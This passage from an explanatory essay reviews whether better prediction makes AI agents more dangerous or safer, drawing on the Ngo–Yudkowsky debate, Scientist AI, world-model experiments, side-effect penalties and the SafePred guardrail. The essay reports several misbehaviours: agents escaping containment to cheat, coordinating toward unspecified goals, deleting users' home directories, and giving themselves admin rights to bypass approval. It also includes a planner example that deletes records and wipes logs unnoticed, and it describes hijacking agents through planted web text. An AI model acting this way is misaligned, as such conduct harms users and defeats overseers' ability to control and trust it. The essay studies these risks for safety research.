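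Ngo had said the case for optimism would be significantly weaker if developers could not teach language models to reason without first training them to perform tasks in complex environments. Text prediction alone produced a good deal of reasoning, but reinforcement learning then added much more. Ngo's claim about what prediction does by default has held up fairly well, but developers went beyond prediction because customers want systems that carry out tasks.

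Yudkowsky's claim gets some support from how easy it is to make a predictor act. As one of the commenters pointed out, a capable enough model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools and a prompt telling it to keep pursuing a goal. However, the first agents that hobbyists built this way in 2023 often got stuck in loops on long tasks, and later ones improved partly because developers trained them on such tasks. This fits Ngo's argument that staying on course is a separate skill. Understanding the world and pursuing goals therefore seem to share enough mechanisms to make it easy to turn a predictor into an agent, but not enough for this to happen automatically.

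Even the prediction stage is not a clean test of whether a model can understand the world without pursuing goals, because people with goals wrote the text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives, and that rewarding it for pleasing evaluators makes the problem worse. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Those incidents show that present methods do not reliably produce understanding without unwanted goals, though Bengio thinks other methods could.

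### Whether the danger lies in the plan or in who carries it out

Ngo also suggested that an AI could write plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in the search for powerful plans. If an AI designs microscopic machines and encodes them as DNA sequences, a laboratory will make the same molecules whether the AI or a person emails the sequences. If nobody can tell what the sequences will do, the person adds no safety. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations would be somewhat less dangerous, but said that anyone could describe the real situation to it and call it hypothetical.

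According to a related argument, an honest AI that simply listed plans that work would list mostly harmful ones. Many plans that would cure cancer, for example, involve acquiring money, laboratories and influence, and most ways of acquiring these conflict with something people value. This argument has the same weakness as counting reward functions, because real searches do not draw plans at random. An AI that learned from human writing will tend to start with the kinds of plan that people propose.

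Some people reply that good plans can be rare and still be easy to find. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so it takes about 7 answers to pick out one plan in a hundred and about 33 to pick out one in ten billion. But this requires a source of answers. If one plan in a hundred million is good and a person needs ten hours to judge each, checking plans at random would take over 100,000 years to find one. A search can be much faster if people can tell which of two bad plans is closer to a good one, as when they train a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing its attempts. However, this also favors plans that only look good to the people comparing them.

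Rohin Shah, who joined a later conversation in the same series, agreed that searching for powerful plans is dangerous. Shah thought that having people carry out the plans raises the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous, though it doesn't remove the danger. For people to cause a disaster by following a plan, it has to be complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads. Shah also thought that the search might end up aimed at an acceptable goal without much special effort.

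Ngo later replied by replacing "cure cancer" with "beat a grandmaster at chess". The argument keeps its form, but chess programs search for winning plans all the time without harming anyone. Ngo guessed that the argument would also fail for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Something other than difficulty must therefore determine when a search becomes dangerous, and the obvious candidate is how much of the world it has to predict. A chess program predicts positions on a board, while an AI looking for a way to found a billion-dollar company has to predict what customers, rivals and regulators will do.

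### Why some foresight is part of the definition of a dangerous agent

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith included this point in his definition of the systems that worried him. These systems meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world. And they have strategic awareness, which means that these models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

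Strategic awareness is consequence prediction applied to power. An agent that lacks it cannot seek power for its usefulness, because it cannot predict that power would be useful. It might still accumulate access rights out of a habit that training rewarded, but it would not adapt when the habit stopped working. A chess program plans at a superhuman level but has no strategic awareness, because its model does not include the person who can unplug the computer.

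On Carlsmith's definition, improving an agent's predictions can help make it dangerous, but only if the improvement covers the effects of gaining and keeping power. Knowing which programs read which files is not strategic awareness, but knowing what would happen if the agent gave itself administrator rights comes much closer. A careful agent also needs to know this, because it must foresee that the new rights would let it bypass a colleague's approval to recognise that it should ask first. Leaving such knowledge out of an agent's world model would remove one route to power-seeking, but also some of the foresight that prevents accidents.

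### Oracles and conditioned predictive models

Another approach is to build an AI that can foresee consequences but does not pursue goals. The oldest version is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Early proposals mostly concerned how to confine a superintelligent system that might already have goals. But rewarding an oracle for accuracy may be enough to give it something like a goal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match, then plays badly to make the prediction come true.

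An oracle that only publishes forecasts can still reduce its error by influencing the events it predicts. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 5 per cent chance of failure, customers stay calm and the chance is indeed 5 per cent. If it publishes 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Either forecast would be correct once published. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. If the oracle's training rewards low error after publication, it favours the 99 per cent forecast, which makes the bank almost certain to fail.

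A user gives a conditioned predictive model some observations and has it predict what text or other data comes next, rather than asking it what is true. For example, the user might supply the title page of a textbook on AI safety dated 2067 and have the model predict the first chapter. The model needs no goals to do this, but it may predict what an agent with goals would write. A malicious superintelligence might be writing the textbooks by 2067, in which case an accurate model would predict manipulative text.

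The more impressive the work a user asks for, the more likely the model is to predict that such an AI wrote it. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent probability that such an AI wrote the chapter, and that the AI would produce a brilliant solution half the time, while human authors would do so one time in a thousand. If the user specifies that the chapter contains a brilliant solution, the probability that the AI wrote it rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. Supporters of the approach therefore suggest describing worlds in which people solved the problem without advanced AI. They accept that this works only up to the level that people could have reached by themselves. They also worry that a careless user could build an agent by training a model to take whatever actions lead to futures that a predicted human would approve of.

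### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of actions open to a system. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

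The design begins with a process called contextualization, which rewrites most of the training data as a record of who said what. For example, the record would say that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though his claim is false. The system has to estimate from all the evidence whether the claim itself is true. A user can then ask how likely a statement is to be true rather than what someone would write. This should reduce the influence of the malicious textbook author, because any of that author's claims in the data count only as evidence about the author and the world.

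The central part, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training pushes Q towards the probability that follows from a broad prior belief P₀ and a fixed dataset D:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D).

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may favour one version of the Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues even rule out choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release. This requirement applies Yudkowsky's test for the cat's visual cortex to the engineering of the Predictor.

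It also deals with the bank, because the Predictor can estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the published forecast is 5 per cent or 99 per cent, without gaining anything from either outcome. Somebody still has to choose which forecast to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this choice moves to the Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, where it is supposed to follow written rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers about the effects of possible forecasts remains an open problem.

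The safety case rests on an inequality:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is an upper bound on the share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. C is an upper bound on how much training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They argue that C is small because training never rewards such coordination.

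Yudkowsky's argument bears mainly on C. If general search machinery makes predictions more accurate, training will favour it even though nobody rewards consequences. Scientist AI allows some search in a separate component, the Explainer, which proposes hypotheses and proof sketches for the Predictor to judge. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden goal-seeking process could still form inside the Predictor, but it would have to show up in the explanations or distort many safety judgments at once, which training penalises. This is a reasonable answer to the red-car comparison, because a model can have the machinery to deceive without giving coordinated false answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether the penalty would be strong enough in a real network.

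The system was still being built in November 2026, according to Be Giant, and LawZero is testing components at increasing scale. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it. They also want to train the Predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model, so it has to learn in a new way much of what current models already know. The safety case also leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It therefore would not cover a Predictor that failed to foresee that a command would delete someone's home directory, as happened with GPT-5.6.

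### How a predictor becomes a planner

Someone with access to an honest predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. Describe the present situation and choose a goal.
2. List some possible actions.
3. For each action, ask the predictor how likely the goal is if someone takes that action.
4. Carry out the action with the highest probability, record what happens and start again.

Suppose the goal is to make the accounts records disappear without anyone noticing before the next quarter. The predictor might estimate the chance of success at 0 per cent for clearing temporary files, 30 per cent for deleting the records, and 80 per cent for deleting the records and wiping the logs. The program then deletes the records and wipes the logs, because that has the highest estimate. The predictor has no goal of its own and does not skew its estimates towards any outcome. But the first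 step supplied a goal and the last step chose an action to achieve it, so the system as a whole is an agent although its predictor is not.

The loop is easy to write but may be slow. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 10 trillion sequences, far too many to ask about one by one. The program needs something to suggest a few promising actions, which an ordinary language model can do.

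Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not stop people from using the Predictor inside an agent. They want any agency to be in the Scaffold, where people can inspect it, and they use the Predictor as a guardrail that estimates the harm from releasing each answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "no prediction".

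A planning loop could send less conspicuous questions, such as when a script next runs or how long a server keeps its logs. The Predictor has no memory between questions, so the guardrail could detect the pattern only if the Scaffold supplied the earlier questions as context. Fornasiere and colleagues would also bar public users from asking about the behaviour of agents, which would remove the forecasts of human reactions that deception depends on. But one of their examples of a useful question is whether a policy would cut carbon emissions, which depends on how people and companies react to it.

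All these protections are outside the Predictor itself, so anyone who steals a copy or trains a similar model can use it without them. Bengio and colleagues' safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

### The planning overhang

Even if nobody turns a predictor into an agent, later agents could consult it. People who worry about this call it a "planning overhang", by analogy with the idea that spare computer hardware could let a new AI program grow powerful very quickly. They had hoped that the first goal-seeking AIs would be poor planners, with about as much influence as an ordinary person who understands little about the world, so that people would have time to learn from the AIs' failures. If excellent forecasting tools already exist when such an AI appears, it can use them to make up for its poor planning.

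The argument also implies that some improvements help agents more than they help people. Suppose human planners score 100 on some scale, a new agent scores 20 by itself, and the best forecasting tool scores 90. If researchers improve the tool to 105, people who use it gain 5 points, because they already scored 100, while the agent gains 15, because it had been relying on the tool's 90. Some people who accept this reasoning conclude that it might be safer to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that goal-seeking AIs arrive while the tools are still weak.

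That conclusion relies heavily on a simple model. People benefit from tools that plan less well than they do, because the tools are fast and cheap and detect different things, so the human gain could be much larger than 5 points. People can also use forecasts to find and stop a harmful agent. The order of events has already turned out differently too, since developers build today's agents from the same language models that make the forecasts. These agents improve whenever the underlying model does, without needing a separate tool. The overhang argument still applies to a specialised predictor that is much better than the models inside current agents, which is what LawZero hopes to build. The added danger from such a predictor depends largely on who can query it and whether its guardrail can detect an agent's questions.

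## Experiments on whether better predictions make agents better at tasks

If good predictions help a harmful agent, they should also help a harmless one, which is much easier to test. Some researchers train the agent itself to predict the results of its actions. Others leave the agent unchanged and give it a simulator to consult before it acts. Both then measure how many tasks the agent completes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for agents that work in text, notes that a simulator can also screen actions the agent has proposed, which has more to do with preventing harm than with completing tasks.

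The experiments repeatedly use the same few test environments. In ALFWorld, an agent types commands to do household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary science tasks in a similar way. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks on a computer's command line.

### Training an agent to predict what its actions do

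Developers often train agents by imitation. The model sees a situation and learns to produce the action that an expert took, but it never finds out what would have happened if it had done something else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add that missing information before the imitation begins. One of their examples is an agent learning to book flights:

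1. An expert's demonstration shows the booking page and the expert's next action, which is to enter a valid date.
2. The agent proposes other actions on the same page. One of them is to enter an invalid date, say 31 February.
3. The researchers carry out that action and record the result, a page with an error message.
4. They show the model the old page and the action, and train it to write out the new page, error message included.
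5. After many such exercises, they train the same model to imitate the expert.

The training in step 4 minimizes −log p(s′ | s, a), where p is the probability the model gives to the page that followed. If training raises the probability of the error page from 10 to 90 per cent, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1. This step only teaches the agent what a bad date leads to and doesn't penalize it for entering one.

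The finished agent does not have to write out predictions when it works. Any benefit comes from using one network both to choose actions and to predict their results. Zhu describes these as two conditional distributions derived from the same joint distribution over actions and observations, so practice at one could plausibly improve the other.

Prediction training can also run alongside reinforcement learning. In Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, the agent earns rewards for completing tasks and also learns to predict the results of its own actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, separates prediction training from task training. The model reads records of interactions with computers, reasons about what the computer will return next, and earns a reward for accuracy. It calls no tools during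 this training. The team then tests it as an agent without further training.

The length of a predicted change's description doesn't show how much the change matters to the task. Heating a mug may produce one short line of text but decide whether the agent succeeds, while opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate world model to predict the results of several candidate actions, and a second network, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success from each predicted result. Training makes the agent more likely to choose the action with the highest estimate. It also checks the critic's comparisons against real outcomes and gives little weight to kinds of comparison that have proved unreliable.

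| Method | Agent's size (parameters) | Test | Score without the method (%) | Score with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict first, then imitate an expert | 8 billion | ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 |
| | | WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 |
| Predict during reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| | | WebShop | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| Train only on prediction, then test as an agent | 35 billion | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
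| | | SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| | | Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| Value predicted changes by their effect on success | 4 billion | ALFWorld | 63.5 | 87.5 |
| | | ScienceWorld | 39.3 | 52.9 |

The gains are fairly consistent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested prediction training with three models on eight benchmarks, and scores rose in all 24 combinations, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. They still found a gain on one web benchmark with a 70-billion-parameter model. But an agent that is already good at a task has less to gain. When Lu and colleagues started from a stronger reinforcement learning method and a larger model, success on ALFWorld rose only from 90.8 to 91.8 per cent.

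Their biggest gain was in WebShop, where a small Llama model succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.2 per cent with prediction added. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model rarely earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. With prediction added, it could also learn from failed attempts, because they still showed what its actions did.

### Foresight or extra practice

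An agent that practises prediction also sees more of the environment it will work in. It might improve only because it becomes familiar with how the web pages and error messages look, and then the experiments would be weak evidence about foresight.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the benefit of prediction training depends on the link between actions and their consequences. They paired each action with the result of a different action, so the agent still saw real text from the environment but could no longer learn what each action caused. On ALFWorld, the agent's success rate was 70.0 per cent without prediction training, 72.2 per cent with the mismatched pairs and 77.9 per cent with the correct pairs. On WebShop, the corresponding figures were 60.6, 61.2 and 68.6 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the link, at least for the one small model in this test.

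Some of the apparent benefit of foresight may come from seeing more examples of what not to do. In the imitation experiments, Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained a model to prefer the expert's action over the same alternative actions, without having it predict any results. This produced about half the gain of prediction training (5.8 points instead of 11.3 on WebShop, and 2.3 instead of 5.4 on ALFWorld). "Half" is a rough estimate because the preference training soon became unstable, and the figures come from the best version before it collapsed.

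Learning to predict consequences can also help an agent that makes no predictions when it acts. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained models on records of command-line work, with and without training them to predict the computer's replies. After this training, the two versions of the smaller model scored 4.4 and 4.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After both then had the same reinforcement learning, the predicting version scored 7.2 per cent and the other 5.6. With a larger model, the predicting version did slightly worse on a single attempt (11.0 against 12.3 per cent) but solved more tasks when it had sixteen attempts (27.0 against 23.6).

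Their explanation is that the predicting version kept trying a wider range of commands during reinforcement learning and so had more chances to find one that worked. That is a benefit of knowing how the environment responds, but it is different from looking ahead and rejecting a bad option.

The same study found that training on actions alone made a model worse at predicting the computer's replies than it had been before any agent training. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning, which raised one model's success on held-out tasks from 35.3 to 60.3 per cent but barely changed how well it predicted terminal output. An agent can become much better at its job without becoming better at predicting what its commands will do. This may matter more for safety than the gains in the table, because accidents should become more common in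 that situation.

Adding a prediction loss roughly doubled the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in that study, from 5.2 to 10.8 per cent for the larger model. But for a model that had already learned from expert demonstrations, the rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.9 per cent.

More prediction training is not always better. When Lu and colleagues used the standard prediction loss instead of one that gives less weight to unpredictable text, the agent succeeded less often than with no prediction training, probably because training went toward predicting product names and random identifiers. *EnvRL* (2026) found that keeping the prediction task at full weight throughout training lowered performance by up to 4.2 points compared with gradually reducing the weight. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, too much weight on prediction could make an agent keep issuing useless commands whose output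 was easy to predict.

The most direct evidence that agents use foresight comes from the written reasoning in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before prediction training, the model expected that changing the routing settings would be enough, and it tried one routing change after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing settings, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded. Across the turns in which the model wrote an explicit prediction, accuracy rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent.

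It is less certain that those better predictions caused the higher scores. The paper compares the trained model with the same model before the extra training, so an equal amount of training on some other hard reasoning task might have done as well. The Qwen team says that predicting an environment exercises reasoning, general knowledge and the ability to handle long texts. All of these would help an agent even without better predictions.

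Gao and colleagues ran more controls, which suggest that their headline gain may not come from foresight alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning with about 50 per cent more practice reached 83.1 per cent on ALFWorld, not far below the new method's 87.5, so on this easier test prediction mostly served as a substitute for extra practice. They also built a version that learned how promising each action was directly from past outcomes, without predicting what the action would lead to. It reached 46.1 per cent on ScienceWorld, and the matching version with a world model reached 47.2, a difference well within the variation between runs. The full method reached 52.9 per cent by also using the predictions to improve the critic.

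Training agents to predict without any judgment of what matters helped in one environment but not in a harder one. When Gao and colleagues added the prediction loss of Lu and colleagues to ordinary reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 63.5 to 85.4 per cent on ALFWorld but fell slightly on ScienceWorld, from 39.3 to 35.6 per cent. Each result with the added loss comes from a single training run.

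### Giving an agent a simulator

WebDreamer, a 2025 system for browsing the web, is an early example of the other approach. According to Gao and colleagues, a language model predicts what each possible action would do, a prompted judge scores the predicted results, and the agent takes the action with the best score.

Gao and colleagues used a similar arrangement in a preliminary test, which comes closest to the experiment needed to examine the worry about foresight. They kept the agent and the critic the same, changed only the source of the predictions, and found that the agent succeeded more often as the predictions improved. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent proposed four actions. It succeeded in 56.9 per cent of games when it took the most common proposal, and in 61.7 per cent when the critic chose among results predicted by an untrained world model. Success rose to 66.4 per cent with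 a trained world model, and to 70.4 per cent with the real results, obtained by trying each action in a copy of the game.

The trained model correctly predicted the exact wording of 99.7 per cent of replies that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed something new, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

In that experiment, a fixed procedure consulted the predictions and acted on them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) let the agent decide whether to consult the predictions and how to act on them. It tested nine models that handle both images and text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, on four tasks, including crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto targets. An agent could try an action in a simulator, see what happened and then decide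 what to do in the real environment. The simulator was an exact copy of that environment, so its forecasts were perfect.

Average success fell for six of the nine models when they had access to the simulator. It stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The largest drop was Llama 4 Maverick's, from 35 to 27 per cent. Some tasks showed clear gains, such as GPT-5's rise from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent on the box puzzle.

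Qian and colleagues say that models seldom call the simulator and that more capable models call it less, but their figures only partly support this. On the agent tasks, the share of cases in which a model used the simulator at least once ranged from 7 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 99.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Larger GPT models did call it less (21 per cent for GPT-5 against 61 per cent for GPT-5-mini), but larger Llama models called it more, and the smallest Qwen model called it least of all. Rates fell below 1 per cent only on separate questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator and made almost no difference to accuracy.

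Success fell as agents called the simulator more often, although they may make more calls when a task is going badly. When the researchers required a simulation before each real action, average performance dropped on every agent task, which is stronger evidence that extra simulation can hurt performance.

The paper attributes the failures to problems with deciding what to simulate, understanding the result and acting on it. Some agents kept replanning after each simulation and made no progress. Others tested only the action they already favoured, or discounted the result and became more confident in their first idea. GPT-4o sorted the cases by cause, so the proportions are uncertain. The pattern is still a clear example of the prediction-to-action gap, because these agents did worse even though they could request perfect forecasts.

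A flaw in the set-up may explain part of the result. In the procedure the paper describes, each simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns. Good's theorem shows a benefit only when getting information uses up no resources, so it does not apply here. In practice, an agent that can predict feedback before acting can do worse than one that cannot if looking ahead takes time or the agent handles the forecast badly, although *Qwen-AgentWorld* says that in principle it can do no worse.

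The study also left out the Claude and Gemini families. Its strongest model, GPT-5, is older than GPT-5.6, the model that deleted users' home directories. Newer agents may use simulators better. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) addresses the problem by having agents regulate when they simulate.

Agents can also train inside a simulator. The Qwen team trained a search agent entirely on web pages made up by the team's world model. The agent's score on a test of real web searching rose from 34.0 to 50.3 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent after training with a live search engine. In principle, simulated training lets an agent experience an irreversible loss many times without any real loss. But the agent can learn only about losses that the simulator can produce. When the simulator had no detailed instructions about what should go wrong, similar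 training lowered the score on one test of tool use from 32.4 to 31.5.

### New environments and other players

Some of what agents learn from prediction carries over to new settings. Lu and colleagues trained an agent in one set of ALFWorld rooms and tested it in rooms it had never seen. It succeeded 76.3 per cent of the time with prediction training and 66.7 per cent without. When tested in WebShop, the same household agent succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time with prediction training and 5.7 per cent without, which is nearly double but still poor. The Qwen team reports gains of 9 to 11 points on three benchmarks outside the areas its prediction training covered. This is the best evidence of broad transfer, though the same uncertainty remains about whether foresight caused the gains.

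Other results are less encouraging. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found that predicting the next observation modestly helped agents with familiar teammates, but they still performed poorly when the environment's layout changed. A world model can also become less accurate as the agent improves and reaches new situations. This happened when Gao and colleagues stopped updating their world model during training, and the agent's final success on ScienceWorld was no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

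Outcomes are harder to predict in a game with other players than in a kitchen. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. The agent played against six players controlled by a program trained to imitate people. When the simulator was given everyone's moves, a small trained model was nearly as useful as the real game engine for choosing among ten options. When it was not given the opponents' moves, the agent gained almost nothing from using it. Adding more options improved the chosen plan's predicted result but not its actual result in the game, because the agent increasingly picked plans that the simulator overrated.

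So an agent could become good at predicting software but stay poor at predicting rivals. This gives slight support to the hope that researchers can improve the foresight that prevents accidents without improving strategic capability as much. The support is only slight because the evidence comes from one game and language models that are weak by current standards.

Apart from Diplomacy, which rewards conquest in a board game, none of these tasks rewards deceiving or harming anyone. The success rates also don't measure side effects. An ALFWorld agent scores 1 if it finishes the task within 40 steps and 0 if it does not, regardless of what else it changes in the kitchen. Gao and colleagues' method trains the agent to weigh predicted changes only by their effect on success. The agent can learn not to put the mug away cold, but it has no reason to turn off the tap if leaving it running doesn't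 make it fail.

As with the agent on the full server, what this agent learns from the same training depends on the reward. It could learn to turn off the tap or to hide the flood from the owner, although a kitchen simulator has no owner whose reactions it could learn to predict. To find out whether better prediction helps an agent whatever its objective, researchers would have to test the same model before and after prediction training on tasks that call for deception or harm.

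## Experiments on whether better predictions prevent harm

An agent that foresees a flooded kitchen still needs a reason to turn off the tap. Before language models could act as agents, researchers tried to supply a reason by making an agent pay for the changes it causes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

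r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s₀).

Here r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state after the action, s₀ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of that difference. Designers don't have to list every object the agent should leave alone. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but it still breaks eggs to make an omelette because it would otherwise get no reward.

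Much depends on how d measures a difference. Suppose a room holds two vases and nothing else matters, so there are four states: both intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking one vase it can reach two, and after breaking both, only one. If d depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, it takes its maximum value of 1 as soon as one vase breaks, and the agent has no reason to spare the other. Krakovna and colleagues propose "relative reachability", which averages the loss of access over all states:

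d(s₁; s₀) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s₀; s) − R(s₁; s), 0), summing over all N states s.

R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two.

Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), uses a set of other goals in place of states and penalizes the agent when an action changes how well it could achieve them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that in simple environments, even randomly chosen goals were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had specified. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so in principle it would also discourage an agent from giving itself administrator rights.

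### Good forecasts with the wrong baseline

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. If the baseline for measuring changes is the agent's starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. An agent that could not foresee the customer eating the sushi would leave the dish alone. On a company's server, the same baseline would give an agent a reason to stop people from deleting their own files.

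The obvious fix is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This removes the reason to interfere but creates another problem. In a second test world, the belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. An agent that had rescued the accounts records from a failing disk would have a similar reason to delete them afterwards.

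Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone, so the agent is penalized only once for each change. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent sets it on the belt, the penalty has to compare the predicted future after the action with the predicted future after doing nothing, so it can be only as good as those predictions.

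These experiments used worlds of a few squares, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that such penalties are hard to apply when an agent cannot observe the whole state. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language models by replacing the set of other goals with scores from several overseers. Their system raises the penalty's weight after a violation and lowers it after safe actions. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of violations, but a single violation could still destroy the only copy of something.

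*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change outside what the user authorised as collateral damage, without using a baseline world. Each of its 201 test tasks must therefore specify which objects the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. An agent could perfectly predict what would happen to the accounts folder and still not know whether it had permission to delete it.

### Checking forecasts against written policies

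SafePred, the guardrail that Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, checks each action in five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as upgrading the computer's main Python installation to get a project running.
2. A language model serving as the world model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps, the current plan and a list of safety policies.
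3. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen, and a long-term forecast of whether the action will help the task, create obstacles or lead away from the goal. In this case the project will run, but package managers and system services that need the old version will break.
4. It names the policies that these results would violate, and a fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score.
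5. If the score is below a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it receives the forecast as advice, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a set number of attempts.

The long-term forecast is a general judgment about where the action leads. Chen and colleagues avoid step-by-step simulation because it becomes unreliable.

With SafePred, an agent built on GPT-4o complied with the policies in 99.0 per cent of OS-Harm tasks, up from 87.0 per cent, and completed 35.0 per cent, up from 22.0 per cent. OS-Harm covers both attacks on the agent and the agent's own misbehaviour. On WASP, which tests web agents under attack, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent. HarmonyGuard, a reactive safeguard that judges an action only by the current situation, reached 92.9 per cent compliance on WASP and 76.2 per cent completion, which was 21.4 percentage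 points below SafePred's completion rate.

One mechanism made the agent both safer and more useful. This is plausible because an agent that breaks its own Python installation also has trouble finishing its task. *SafeAgent* (2025), which uses an automated risk simulator to make agents safer, also reports gains in both safety and usefulness. On one test, the share of requests fulfilled by a small Llama model rose from 40.0 to 91.8 per cent.

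The 21.4-point gain is weak evidence that long-term foresight prevents harm. In WASP's attacks, someone plants text on a web page to hijack the agent, and Chen and colleagues class all of these attacks as short-term risks. An agent that ignores the planted text stays on its task, so its safety and task completion both improve even if it doesn't predict long-term consequences.

A better test is the group of OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing passwords in plain text. The percentages imply that there were 44 of these tasks. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of them without protection and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper reports that completion in this group rose from 22.7 to 35.0 per cent, but 35.0 is also the figure for all 100 tasks, and the other results imply that the figure for this group should be 25.0. If so, the agent completed 10 of the long-term tasks without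 SafePred and 11 with it.

Chen and colleagues also tested SafePred with parts removed. Without the advice about the predicted risk, compliance on the long-term tasks was still 100 per cent, but completion fell to 15.9 per cent, lower than with no guardrail. This shows that forecasts can keep an agent compliant without helping it complete the task. Small world models without special training also often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous, which hindered the agent.

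### A guardrail that predicts risk directly

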